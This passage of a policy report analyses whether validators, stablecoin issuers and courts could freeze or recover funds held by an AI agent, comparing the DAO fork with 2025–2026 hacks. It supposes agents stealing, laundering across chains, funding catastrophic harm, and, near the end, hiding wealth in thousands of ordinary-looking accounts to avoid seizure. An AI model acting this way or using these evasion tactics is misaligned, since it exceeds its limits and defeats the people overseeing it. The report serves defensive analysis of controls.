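| Public report of the hack | 4 seconds | About a day and a half |
| Last of the money reaches an exchange or mixer | Just under 3 minutes | 9.3 days |

Two seconds is less than the gap between Ethereum's blocks, so the fastest theft presumably happened on a faster blockchain. In about 76 percent of cases, the thieves moved money before the hack became public, and in about a fifth, all the money had reached an exchange or mixer by then. Victims and others recovered only about 7 percent of the stolen money.

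The average of 9.3 days probably understates how long laundering takes. Global Ledger's breakdown by duration covers only about 56 percent of the hacks, so the average seems to leave out thieves who had not finished laundering. About half of the stolen money was still unspent.

Much of this slowness is deliberate. Thieves often split the money into small amounts and wait until fewer people are watching. After the Kelp theft of 18 April 2026, a large part of the stolen money did not move for almost three days. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the thieves moved about $175 million into two new wallets on 21 April, shortly after Arbitrum's council froze the ether it could reach.

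An AI agent could hardly move stolen money faster than the fastest thieves, who must already use software to do it in two seconds. But it could bring the average time much closer to that record, because an agent doesn't sleep and can plan the transfers before the theft. MPost's *TRM Labs Report* (2026), a summary of work by the tracing company TRM Labs, describes agents that can split funds, choose bridges and exchange currencies in seconds. It also says that such speed contributed to a $1.46 billion theft in 2025, evidently the one from Bybit, but gives no evidence that AI agents moved that money.

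An agent might still decide, like many human thieves, that waiting is safer. The DAO attacker waited for weeks on Ethereum Classic after withdrawing the coins. But rescuers can't rely on a delay that the thief can end at any moment.

Some losses would be accidents rather than attempts by an agent to get away with the money. An agent that pays the wrong account has no reason to move the money again, and often won't have the key to do so. How long the money stays there then depends on the recipient.

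### An agent drains one large contract

Suppose an agent finds a bug in a lending contract that holds 100,000 ether, worth about $135 million at the price in early December 2026. If the agent takes 5,000 ether in each block, the contract will be empty after 20 blocks, or about four minutes. The DAO attacker needed six hours to take 30 percent of the fund.

The ether is now in the agent's own account. In the next table, the middle column comes from 2016 and the last one uses assumptions that are deliberately optimistic for the rescuers:

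| Task | The DAO | Assumed for the agent's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hours | 1 minute |
| Establishing what happened | Less than a day | 1 hour |
| Agreement | About 29 days | 1 day |
| Building and deploying | 4 to 5 days | 1 day |
| **Total** | **33 days** | **About 2 days** |
| **Response window** | **34 days for a simple fork** | **12 seconds, if the agent moves the ether in the next block** |

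Even this rescue, more than fifteen times as fast as the one in 2016, would come about 14,400 blocks too late. Quicker detection would barely help, because reaching agreement and preparing the software take up almost all of the two days. Arbitrum's council needed only nine signatures and had used its method once before, yet it took about a day to act in October 2026.

The better chance is to stop the drain while it is running. Some contracts let a named person or program pause withdrawals. If people needed 30 minutes to find each other and sign the pause, the contract would already be empty. But if a monitoring program recognised the attack after the third withdrawal and got a pause into the next block ahead of the agent's fourth, the agent would have 15,000 ether and the other 85,000 would be safe.

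A program can't do this if the agent takes everything in one transaction. It might see the transaction waiting to enter a block and try to get its own transaction in first, but an agent can send transactions to validators privately. A limit in the contract's code would work better. If the contract let out no more than 1,000 ether an hour, the drain would take about 100 hours, and people who paused the contract after 30 minutes would lose at most 1,000 ether.

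Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) recommends circuit breakers of this sort, comparing them to the rules that halt trading on stock markets. Circuit breakers also delay honest users. Someone with 10,000 ether in the contract would need at least ten hours to withdraw it, and much longer if a rumour led everyone to withdraw at once.

Monitors also trigger automatic pauses by mistake. Suppose a monitor checks a million transactions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would raise 100 false alarms a day, while Global Ledger counted only 255 hacks in all of 2025. A few minutes' pause may be acceptable for the sake of safety at a lending contract, especially if the monitor watches only that contract and is tuned to its normal use.

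Mistakes are more serious when a program blacklists people. Richard Sanders, an investigator quoted in Global Ledger's full-year report, argues that fast community alerts are useful only if a credible party has verified the data, and that companies should never label an address without evidence. TRM recommends automating alerts but leaving critical decisions to people. Both positions are sensible, but they give an agent extra minutes or hours to move the money. Automation may therefore be best used to impose a short pause that expires unless a person confirms it.

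### An agent spreads the money across many wallets and chains

Suppose instead that an agent already has 10,000 stolen ether. In each block, every account that holds some of it sends half to a new account. After ten blocks, or two minutes, the ether is in 1,024 accounts with just under 10 ether each.

This would defeat anyone adding addresses to a blacklist by hand, but the ether could still be recovered. The ledger shows all 1,024 accounts and how the ether reached them. The 2016 fork emptied 116 accounts, and a program could list a thousand almost as easily. A state change could return all the ether because the agent still holds all of it.

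The problem begins when the agent buys something, because a payment to an honest seller can look exactly like a transfer to another of the agent's accounts on the ledger. Someone has to investigate each transaction, and the agent can make more payments in the meantime.

The agent can't sell everything immediately, because large sales push down the price and attract attention. Assume that it can sell 100 ether a minute, about $135,000 worth, without losing much. The amount that rescuers could still take back without hurting a buyer is then:

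**ether left = ether stolen − 100 × minutes since selling began**

| Time until someone stops the sales | Left from 10,000 ether | Left from 200,000 ether |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9,000 | 199,000 |
| 30 minutes | 7,000 | 197,000 |
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 194,000 |
| 1 day | None | 56,000 |
| 33 days | None | None |

At this rate, an agent would sell the smaller sum in 100 minutes and the larger one in about 33 hours. A larger theft therefore leaves more time, provided that having more to sell doesn't let the agent sell faster. The assumed rate seems reasonable for a large theft. Bybit's thieves would have sold their 401,000 ether in just under three days at that rate, and they did disperse it within days.

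However, nobody on Ethereum can stop the sales in 10 minutes or even a day. People can at best warn the exchanges and bridges where the agent might sell. Andriy Velykyy, who runs the bridge Allbridge, told Global Ledger that his company checks transactions with several tracing firms before letting them through, and that bridges "just aren't an easy option for attackers anymore".

Global Ledger's own figures give some reason to doubt this. Thieves sent about $2 billion across bridges in 2025, almost half of everything stolen. Excluding the Bybit theft, the amount roughly quadrupled from the first half of the year to the second. The total fell from about $1.5 billion to $511 million only because Bybit accounted for $1.38 billion of the first-half figure.

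Each bridge to another blockchain also adds a community that would have to agree to a rescue. If the agent sends a third of its ether to each of two other blockchains, a state change on Ethereum can reach only the remaining third. The other two communities would each have to notice, investigate and agree separately, and the agent could move the funds again in a few transactions while they did so.

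Public ledgers do help over a longer period. TRM notes that investigators can use them to reconstruct what an agent did and who controlled it, even if it used many temporary addresses. That may help a court find the agent's owner months later and make the owner pay, but a fork still couldn't recover the ether.

### An agent holds stablecoins

Because an issuer can freeze its stablecoins in a single transaction, building and deploying takes seconds, and the time that matters is how long the issuer takes to decide. Assume that the agent exchanges all its tokens at once after holding them for a while:

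| The agent keeps the tokens for | Freeze after 30 minutes | Freeze after 6 hours | Freeze after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 3 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 3 days | In time | In time | In time |

Tether says it froze the Binance thieves' tokens within 30 minutes, so the delay in the first column is possible. The two-day column is an assumption about how long a court order might take. A fast agent that expects a freeze can move its funds before any of these freezes, but a company willing to act on its own judgement might catch a slower one.

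The theft from Drift on 1 April 2026 shows how much this willingness matters. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that the thieves converted the stolen assets into Circle's USDC before moving them off the Solana blockchain. The investigator ZachXBT, quoted in The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*, said they sent more than $230 million to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer system, and that Circle had six hours to freeze it. Unchained's *Circle faces backlash for failing to freeze stolen USDC* quotes the researcher Specter as saying that the thieves held USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it.

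Either period would have been long enough for a freeze at Tether's speed, but Circle did not freeze the money. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that a private company freezing people's funds at its own discretion would face a "moral quandary". A few days after the theft, Circle said that it freezes funds only when an authority legally compels it to. It argued that this policy protects every holder of USDC from arbitrary or political interference.

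The argument is serious because a company that freezes first and investigates later will sometimes freeze an innocent person's savings. But a thief can move stablecoins in seconds, and no court can issue an order that fast. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* cites a Milwaukee County detective who knew of more than a dozen cases in which either Circle had declined a police request or a court order had come too late. Tether grants some police requests without a court order.

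Court orders sometimes work even when they come late. In one Wisconsin fraud case, a court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC roughly three months after the scam began. Circle complied immediately, and the scammer had not yet moved the tokens. A well-designed agent could avoid that mistake by moving its funds sooner.

Circle accepts that the law is too slow. It says the tools for faster freezes already exist but the legal rules to authorise them are still incomplete, and it wants lawmakers to protect issuers that act fast within set limits. It can also move faster than the Drift case suggests, since it froze more than $800 million within about a day of the Binance theft. Still, its policy matters a good deal for AI-held funds because, if Wu is right that agents pay mainly in USDC, the token they use most comes from the issuer more reluctant to freeze.

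### An agent's money sits behind a compulsory delay

The owner of an agent can deliberately recreate the most useful part of The DAO's code, the delay before funds could be withdrawn. Suppose a company puts 10,000 ether in a smart contract for its agent to manage. The agent can make payments of up to 10 ether immediately, but larger payments wait seven days, during which the company can cancel them. A program emails the company as soon as the agent requests a larger payment.

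With a seven-day delay, staff who take a day to read the email and two days to investigate can cancel on day three, with four days to spare. They don't need validators, an issuer or a court. The Australian officials took five days and 15 hours to switch off the portal after OpenAI's email, so a seven-day delay would have given them enough time, but a three-day delay would not.

The power to cancel a payment is as important as the delay. The DAO's code delayed the attacker but gave nobody a simple way to take the ether back, so most of the network had to change its software. If the company's contract also lacked a simple way to recover funds, a fork as slow as the one in 2016 would take 33 days, 26 more than a seven-day delay allows. Lengthening the delay to 33 days would hold up legitimate payments for just as long.

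The email matters too, because a delay without an alert would have made no difference in the test-wallet case, where OpenAI noticed after 91 days. Even with an alert, a person may still let a bad payment through, since researchers have found weaknesses in human approval of agent spending.

The contract has to count payments together. If it checks only the size of each one, the agent can send the 10,000 ether as 1,001 payments of just under 10 ether. At one payment per block, that would take about three hours and twenty minutes. A daily limit on the total prevents this, and it works as a kind of delay itself:

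**days until the money runs out = balance ÷ daily limit**

If Maria puts $1,000 in a wallet and lets her agent spend up to $50 a day, the agent needs at least 20 days to empty it. If she checks the wallet every week, she can lose at most $350 before she notices. If she doesn't check for 91 days, she can lose the full $1,000 despite the limit.

Delays suit savings much better than everyday spending. An agent that pays a website for each page it reads can't wait a week for every payment. The owner could keep a few days' spending money in an ordinary wallet and the rest in one that delays withdrawals. The twelve-second response window would then apply only to the spending money.

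A bug can still let an agent, or anyone else, get around a withdrawal delay. The DAO's delay held the attacker's ether only because the exploitable flaw happened to be in the split function, not in the function that paid out rewards. An owner who adds a delay to one way of withdrawing funds from a contract also needs to check that no other way is faster.

An owner's seven-day rule also does not apply to ether that the agent steals from someone else and sends to a new account. The victim's contract could have delayed the withdrawal, but only if it already included a delay when the agent found the bug.

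## Would people agree to act against an AI agent's funds?

Ethereum's users might agree to take back ether that an AI agent had stolen from one large contract, if the ether stayed in place long enough. They would almost certainly refuse to take the same amount from an agent that had earned it, even if many of them feared what the agent might buy. Courts, token issuers and exchanges can act without a vote, but none of them can move ether out of an account if only the agent has the key.

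Having time to act doesn't ensure that people will agree. Ethereum's users have never agreed to release the ether in Parity's broken wallets, though they have had since 2017 to do so. With an agent's funds, the other three conditions of 2016 might also be missing: a single exploit, a large share of one currency and a small community.

### Money that nobody stole

The DAO's investors could point to a bug, a list of victims and a time before the attack when all the ether was still in the right place. Critics of an AI agent may have no such evidence if the agent earned its money or received it as a gift.

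Suppose an agent translates documents for 50,000 customers at $20 each and saves the $1 million it earns. People later discover that it has been asking laboratories for the price of dangerous chemicals. The accounts to empty are easy to list, but nobody has a claim to the money. The customers got the translations they paid for, and paying the agent's operator might put the money back under the agent's control.

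The complaint is also about what the agent will do next, so people would have to agree on a prediction. The 2016 fork gave investors back roughly what they had held on a known date, but there is no such date to return to here, because this agent's balance was never wrong.

Agreement would be only a little easier to reach if an agent had earned some of its funds and stolen the rest. If it had earned 900 ether and stolen 100, a fork could return the 100 to its owners. The agent would still have 900, so the fork would do very little for anyone who feared the agent because it was rich.

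### Small shares of many currencies

The Binance theft shows how a very large sum can be a small part of any one currency. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) breaks down the $6.36 billion that tracing firms followed:

| Network | Amount taken | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $3.79 billion | 60% |
| Bitcoin | $1.47 billion | 23% |
| Tron | $628 million | 10% |
| XRP Ledger | $296 million | 5% |
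| Solana | $96 million | 1.5% |
| Five others, including Arbitrum | About $80 million | 1% |

Much of the Ethereum total was in dollar tokens, which issuers could freeze. The ether came to a little over 200,000 coins, about 0.16 percent of the supply. The 18,270 bitcoin were about 0.09 percent of all bitcoin. Most holders of either currency could ignore losses that small.

Recovering all the funds by changing ledgers would have required ten separate decisions. An agent that spread its savings across many currencies would have the same protection, whether or not it spread them for that reason.

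### Who decides on Ethereum now?

In 2016, two pool operators controlled more than 42 percent of Ethereum's mining power. Validators have since replaced miners, but the number of validators is a poor guide to how many people control them. Each validator needs a deposit of at least 32 ether, so one company, BitMine, could back about 163,000 validators with its 5.2 million deposited ether.

BitMine (2026) claims to have deposited more ether than anyone else. Its deposit is 4.3 percent of the supply. If 30 percent of all ether were on deposit, BitMine would have about 14 percent of the votes, while the largest pool in 2016 had a quarter of the mining power. A service that runs validators for many customers could control more votes than BitMine without owning the ether.

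Validators usually let specialised companies called builders choose the transactions and offer them finished blocks. A handful of builders produce a large part of Ethereum's blocks, according to CVJ.CH's *Quantum-Computing*, an article on Ethereum's plans. A builder can leave a payment out of its blocks but cannot change anyone's balance.

More people also take part in writing the rules. Each computer on the network now runs two programs, one to process transactions and one to agree on blocks, and several teams write competing versions of each. The developers hold regular calls and seek rough consensus instead of counting votes. Blockworks' *Ethereum consensus shifts on EVM upgrade* reports that more than 100 people joined a call in 2025 about a disputed change to the way Ethereum runs contracts. The change had taken years of work and had strong technical support, but the developers dropped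 it from the next upgrade because they could not reach consensus.

That upgrade went live in December 2025. Almost a year later, The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the next upgrade still had no date on Ethereum itself. An emergency change to a few balances would need much less testing, but all the teams would still have to agree to include it.

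Companies that issue dollar tokens now have an influence over forks that nobody had in 2016. If Ethereum split, every USDC would exist on both chains, but Circle would have only one dollar to back both copies. It would have to choose which chain's tokens to redeem, and the tokens on the other chain would be worth almost nothing. Exchanges and lending contracts that depend on USDC would have a strong reason to follow Circle's choice. If Circle and Tether both backed the same side, that might settle a fork faster than any poll of ether holders.

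| | 2016 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds blocks | Miners, mostly through a few pools | Validators, often with blocks from a handful of builders |
| Large single holders of power | Dwarfpool, with about 25% of mining power | BitMine, with about 14% of votes if 30% of ether is on deposit |
| People shaping the software | Seven core developers, by Quartz's count | Many teams, with over 100 people on one disputed call |
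| Companies whose choice others would follow | Exchanges | Exchanges and the issuers of dollar tokens |

So more people can refuse a fork now than in 2016, but a fairly small group may still be able to make a proposed fork succeed.

### An agent steals 5 percent of all ether

Suppose an agent uses a bug to take 5 percent of all existing ether from one contract. That is about 6.1 million ether, worth $8.3 billion at the price in early December 2026, and a slightly larger share than the DAO attacker took. Suppose also that a delay in the contract's code prevents the ether from being moved for two months, and that the contract's records show who deposited it.

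Supporters of a fork could reuse nearly all the arguments made in 2016. There are victims to repay, the ether has not reached any honest buyer, and doing nothing would favour the thief. The fear that the thief might gain power over the network is also more immediate now that Ethereum uses proof of stake. If 30 percent of all ether were staked, including the stolen coins, the agent would have a sixth of the votes.

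In the letter, "The Attacker" claimed that the code permitted the drain. An agent's operator could make the same claim, but only by coming forward as the person responsible for a loss of $8.3 billion. The operator might therefore resist a fork less than people expected the attacker to in 2016.

Opponents of a fork would have more arguments than they did in 2016. They could cite the refusals since then and the result of Buterin's later poll. A split would also do more damage now that loans and dollar tokens depend on Ethereum. If the agent belonged to a company rich enough to repay the victims, as Binance promised to repay its customers, there would be little pressure for a fork.

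It is hard to predict whether people would agree to act against an AI agent's funds. No theft since 2016 has combined as large a share of ether as the DAO theft with a long delay before the thief could move the funds, so the refusals to intervene in smaller or faster cases don't show what people would do in a similar one.

### An agent earns the same amount

Suppose the agent has earned its 6.1 million ether by trading legally over several years. Nobody has a claim against it. But researchers who have studied the agent believe it wants to buy something terrible, such as the means to make a biological weapon.

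Marino and Juels explain why people might fear a rich agent even if its stated goal were harmless. Money makes nearly every goal easier to reach, so agents with very different aims could all have a reason to collect it. Marino and Juels add that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is almost the same as being able to acquire resources, a dangerous capability that safety researchers already test for.

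By the same argument, the agent's wealth is poor evidence of its plans. If an agent that wants to cure malaria and an agent that wants to kill people would both save ether, nobody can tell them apart by their savings. People who wanted a fork would need other evidence, perhaps messages to suppliers or records of the agent's reasoning, and thousands of strangers would have to find it convincing.

BitMine's holding further weakens any objection based on size. The company holds 4.98 percent of all ether and openly aims for 5 percent, and nobody has proposed taking any of it. The Block's *Bitmine adds 7,640 ETH* (2026) reports that BitMine expects to earn $263 million a year in rewards once it has staked all its ether. An agent with the same holding could earn a similar income without selling its original ether. It would have slower access to that ether, however, because validators have to queue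 to withdraw their deposits.

Supporters would also have to decide where the ether should go. Destroying it, the most obvious option, would raise the value of any ether they held themselves. If 5 percent of all ether were destroyed and the total value of ether stayed the same, each remaining coin would be worth 1 ÷ 0.95 times as much, a gain of about 5.3 percent, or roughly $71,000 for someone with 1,000 ether. Freezing the agent's ether permanently would have nearly the same effect. Sending it to a charity would avoid this problem, but supporters would then argue about which charity to choose.

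The arguments of 2016 carry over unevenly:

| Argument in 2016 | The agent stole the ether | The agent earned the ether |
|---|---|---|
| The victims should get their money back | Applies | There are no victims |
| Doing nothing favours a thief | Applies | There is no thief |
| A sudden sale could ruin the price | Applies | Applies, but equally to BitMine |
| The holder could gain power over the network | Applies | Applies, but equally to BitMine |
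| A rescue encourages careless investors | Applies | Nobody receives a refund |
| Users were promised a network without interference | Applies | Much stronger, since the holder broke no rule |
| Officials will ask for the same treatment of others | Applies | Much stronger, since suspicion would be enough |

In the right-hand column, the best arguments for the 2016 fork no longer apply, and the best arguments against it become stronger. People who fear this agent would do better to focus on what it tries to buy. A laboratory can refuse an order without any validator's agreement, and police can investigate the order as they would anyone else's.

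### What the sanctions on Tornado Cash achieved

Governments can put pressure on a blockchain without a fork. The longest test of this involved Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts on Ethereum. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned it and accused it of laundering more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from using it. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at Tornado Cash addresses the same day, and Dutch police arrested a Tornado Cash developer two days later.

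The contracts kept running because nobody could edit or remove them. Some of the companies that assembled Ethereum's blocks left out transactions involving the mixer, but others went on including them. A sanctioned transaction therefore had to wait until a willing company or validator produced a block:

**average wait = 12 seconds ÷ share of blocks that still accept the transaction**

| Blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait |
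|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 90% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes |

Exclusion can stop a payment only if every block producer takes part, or if most validators also reject any block that contains it. Rejecting other producers' blocks is a soft fork, which needs the kind of agreement that exclusion was supposed to avoid. Still, delaying a payment even briefly could help against a fast agent. Twenty minutes would be far too short for a fork, but an issuer as quick as Tether might freeze an agent's dollar tokens in little more than that.

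The sanctions lasted about 31 months. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that contracts nobody can change are not property, so the Treasury had no authority to sanction them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling would probably not protect an agent's savings, since ether in an account is much more like ordinary property than a program nobody controls is. The ruling might matter if the agent itself ran as a contract nobody can change.

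Prosecuting the mixer's developers had more lasting effects than sanctioning its contracts. A Dutch court sentenced one developer to more than five years in prison, though he appealed, and an American jury convicted another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The mixer was still running after the sanctions ended, and the Binance attackers used it to fund their operation in 2026.

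American agencies tried a softer approach after that theft. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authority's investigators urged companies to block transactions "with or derived from" the thieves' addresses. The full list of those they addressed, quoted in ETV Bharat's *FBI Blames North Korea For $6.3 Billion Binance Crypto Hack* (2026), includes exchanges, tracing firms, the operators of computers that pass users' requests to a blockchain, and the operators of THORChain, a network for swapping coins between chains. The list doesn't mention Ethereum's validators, and the agencies didn't ask for a fork. The amount frozen hardly grew in the following month.

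Ethereum's developers may soon make it harder to keep transactions out of blocks. They are considering a change called FOCIL, in which a committee of validators would require the next block to include valid transactions from the public queue. CVJ.CH reports that about 60 researchers and engineers at the Ethereum Foundation rated 62 proposals for a future upgrade and considered only two essential, one of which was FOCIL. The same foundation released software in June 2016 to block transactions from The DAO.

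FOCIL's place in the upgrade isn't certain. On 26 November 2026, developers debated dropping it to concentrate on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers, and The Block reports that they made no final decision. If they adopt it, builders will find it harder to exclude anyone's payments, including an agent's, but a hard fork would still be possible.

### Could a catastrophe bring faster agreement?

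People might agree much faster than in 2016 if an agent had already done something terrible. Suppose an agent pays criminals to cut off a city's electricity, people die, and most of the agent's ether is still in a known account. People would no longer need to predict the agent's intentions. The ether could go to the victims, even though they had never owned it.

Validators on smaller networks can act quickly. Daodu (2026) reports in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that validators on Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, discarded 11,000 blocks after the exploit on 30 August 2026. The rollback erased nearly two hours of everyone's transactions. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not have done the same.

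Practice also helps a council act quickly. Arbitrum's council took two to three days to freeze the ether from the Kelp theft in April 2026. In October it froze some of the Binance money at 00:08 UTC on the day after the attack, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. That was about four hours after the first transfers, though the Binance theft was also impossible to overlook.

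A catastrophe would make people on Ethereum more willing to act against an agent's funds, but it would do less to change the procedures for doing so. Several teams would still have to write and release the software, and everyone would need convincing evidence of who controlled the account. The FBI took about two days to name those behind the Binance theft. An agent might also pay through several intermediaries, so the first account investigators found might belong to someone else.

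Courts, issuers and exchanges can act without waiting for people to agree. A judge can order an exchange to hold an agent's deposit, although the agent could avoid exchanges that have strict checks. A judge can also order the agent's operator to pay compensation.

An agent that had read about The DAO could avoid most of these dangers by looking ordinary. It could divide $8.3 billion among 83,000 accounts of $100,000 each, spread them over several currencies and trade at the same pace as everyone else. No single balance would be large enough to cause alarm or justify a fork.

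To buy something for $500 million, the agent would have to combine the money from 5,000 of those accounts or find a seller who accepted thousands of separate payments. Either would be much harder to hide than the savings, which a careful agent could keep hidden for years.

### A standing power to seize funds

If agreement after the fact is too slow, people could give a council or a group of validators permanent authority to freeze or take dangerous funds, but they would need a rule for using it. When Gnosis Chain's validators returned the Balancer money in 2025, Ignas asked whether the chain would fork for every hack or only for losses above 5 percent of the money deposited there, and why 5 percent rather than 3. *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty* (Barbosa, 2025) quotes him and notes that other chains, including Sui, had already intervened after thefts.

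An AI agent can also stay below any published limit on size, while a lawful company such as BitMine may go above it. The rule would then apply mostly to holders who had no reason to hide.

A rule based on suspicious behaviour would catch innocent people too. Suppose that 10,000 accounts are large enough to matter and that agents planning serious harm control 10 of them. A test that identifies 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would flag about 100 innocent accounts along with the 9. Investigators could sort these out if they had a few weeks, but they wouldn't have that long if they had to act before an agent could move its money.

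The words "derived from" in the FBI's request could also affect honest third parties. An exchange that follows the request strictly may refuse a customer who sold a car to someone who once traded with the thieves.

Todd's worry about pressure from officials applies even more to a council with a standing power. Ethereum's developers can tell officials that a fork needs the agreement of people all over the world, but the council's members could not say this about their own power. A government that wanted to stop payments to its critics would only need to call those critics dangerous.

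Supporters can reply that a few people already have such powers on Arbitrum and elsewhere, and that clear rules would be safer than improvising. Schommers defended the Gnosis validators' power to The Defiant by calling it temporary, but that gives little guidance on when it should end, and each successful rescue is a reason to keep it a little longer.

The terms of the proposal to return the frozen money to Binance suggest some useful limits. Arbitrum's token holders were due to finish voting on it on 4 December 2026. Coin Insider reports that Binance would have to keep the money separate while legal proceedings continued and give it up if a court decided that someone else owned it. Binance would also cover the council members' legal costs, with no upper limit, so the party that wants the money would pay if the freeze turned out to be wrong.

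Nobody would have the same reason to accept that drawback for an agent that had earned its money, because no previous owner would want it back. A government could instead promise to pay for mistakes and have any freeze end after a few days unless a court extended it. This would discourage careless use of the power and limit the harm to lawful holders. The danger Todd described would remain, since a government willing to abuse the power might also control the court.
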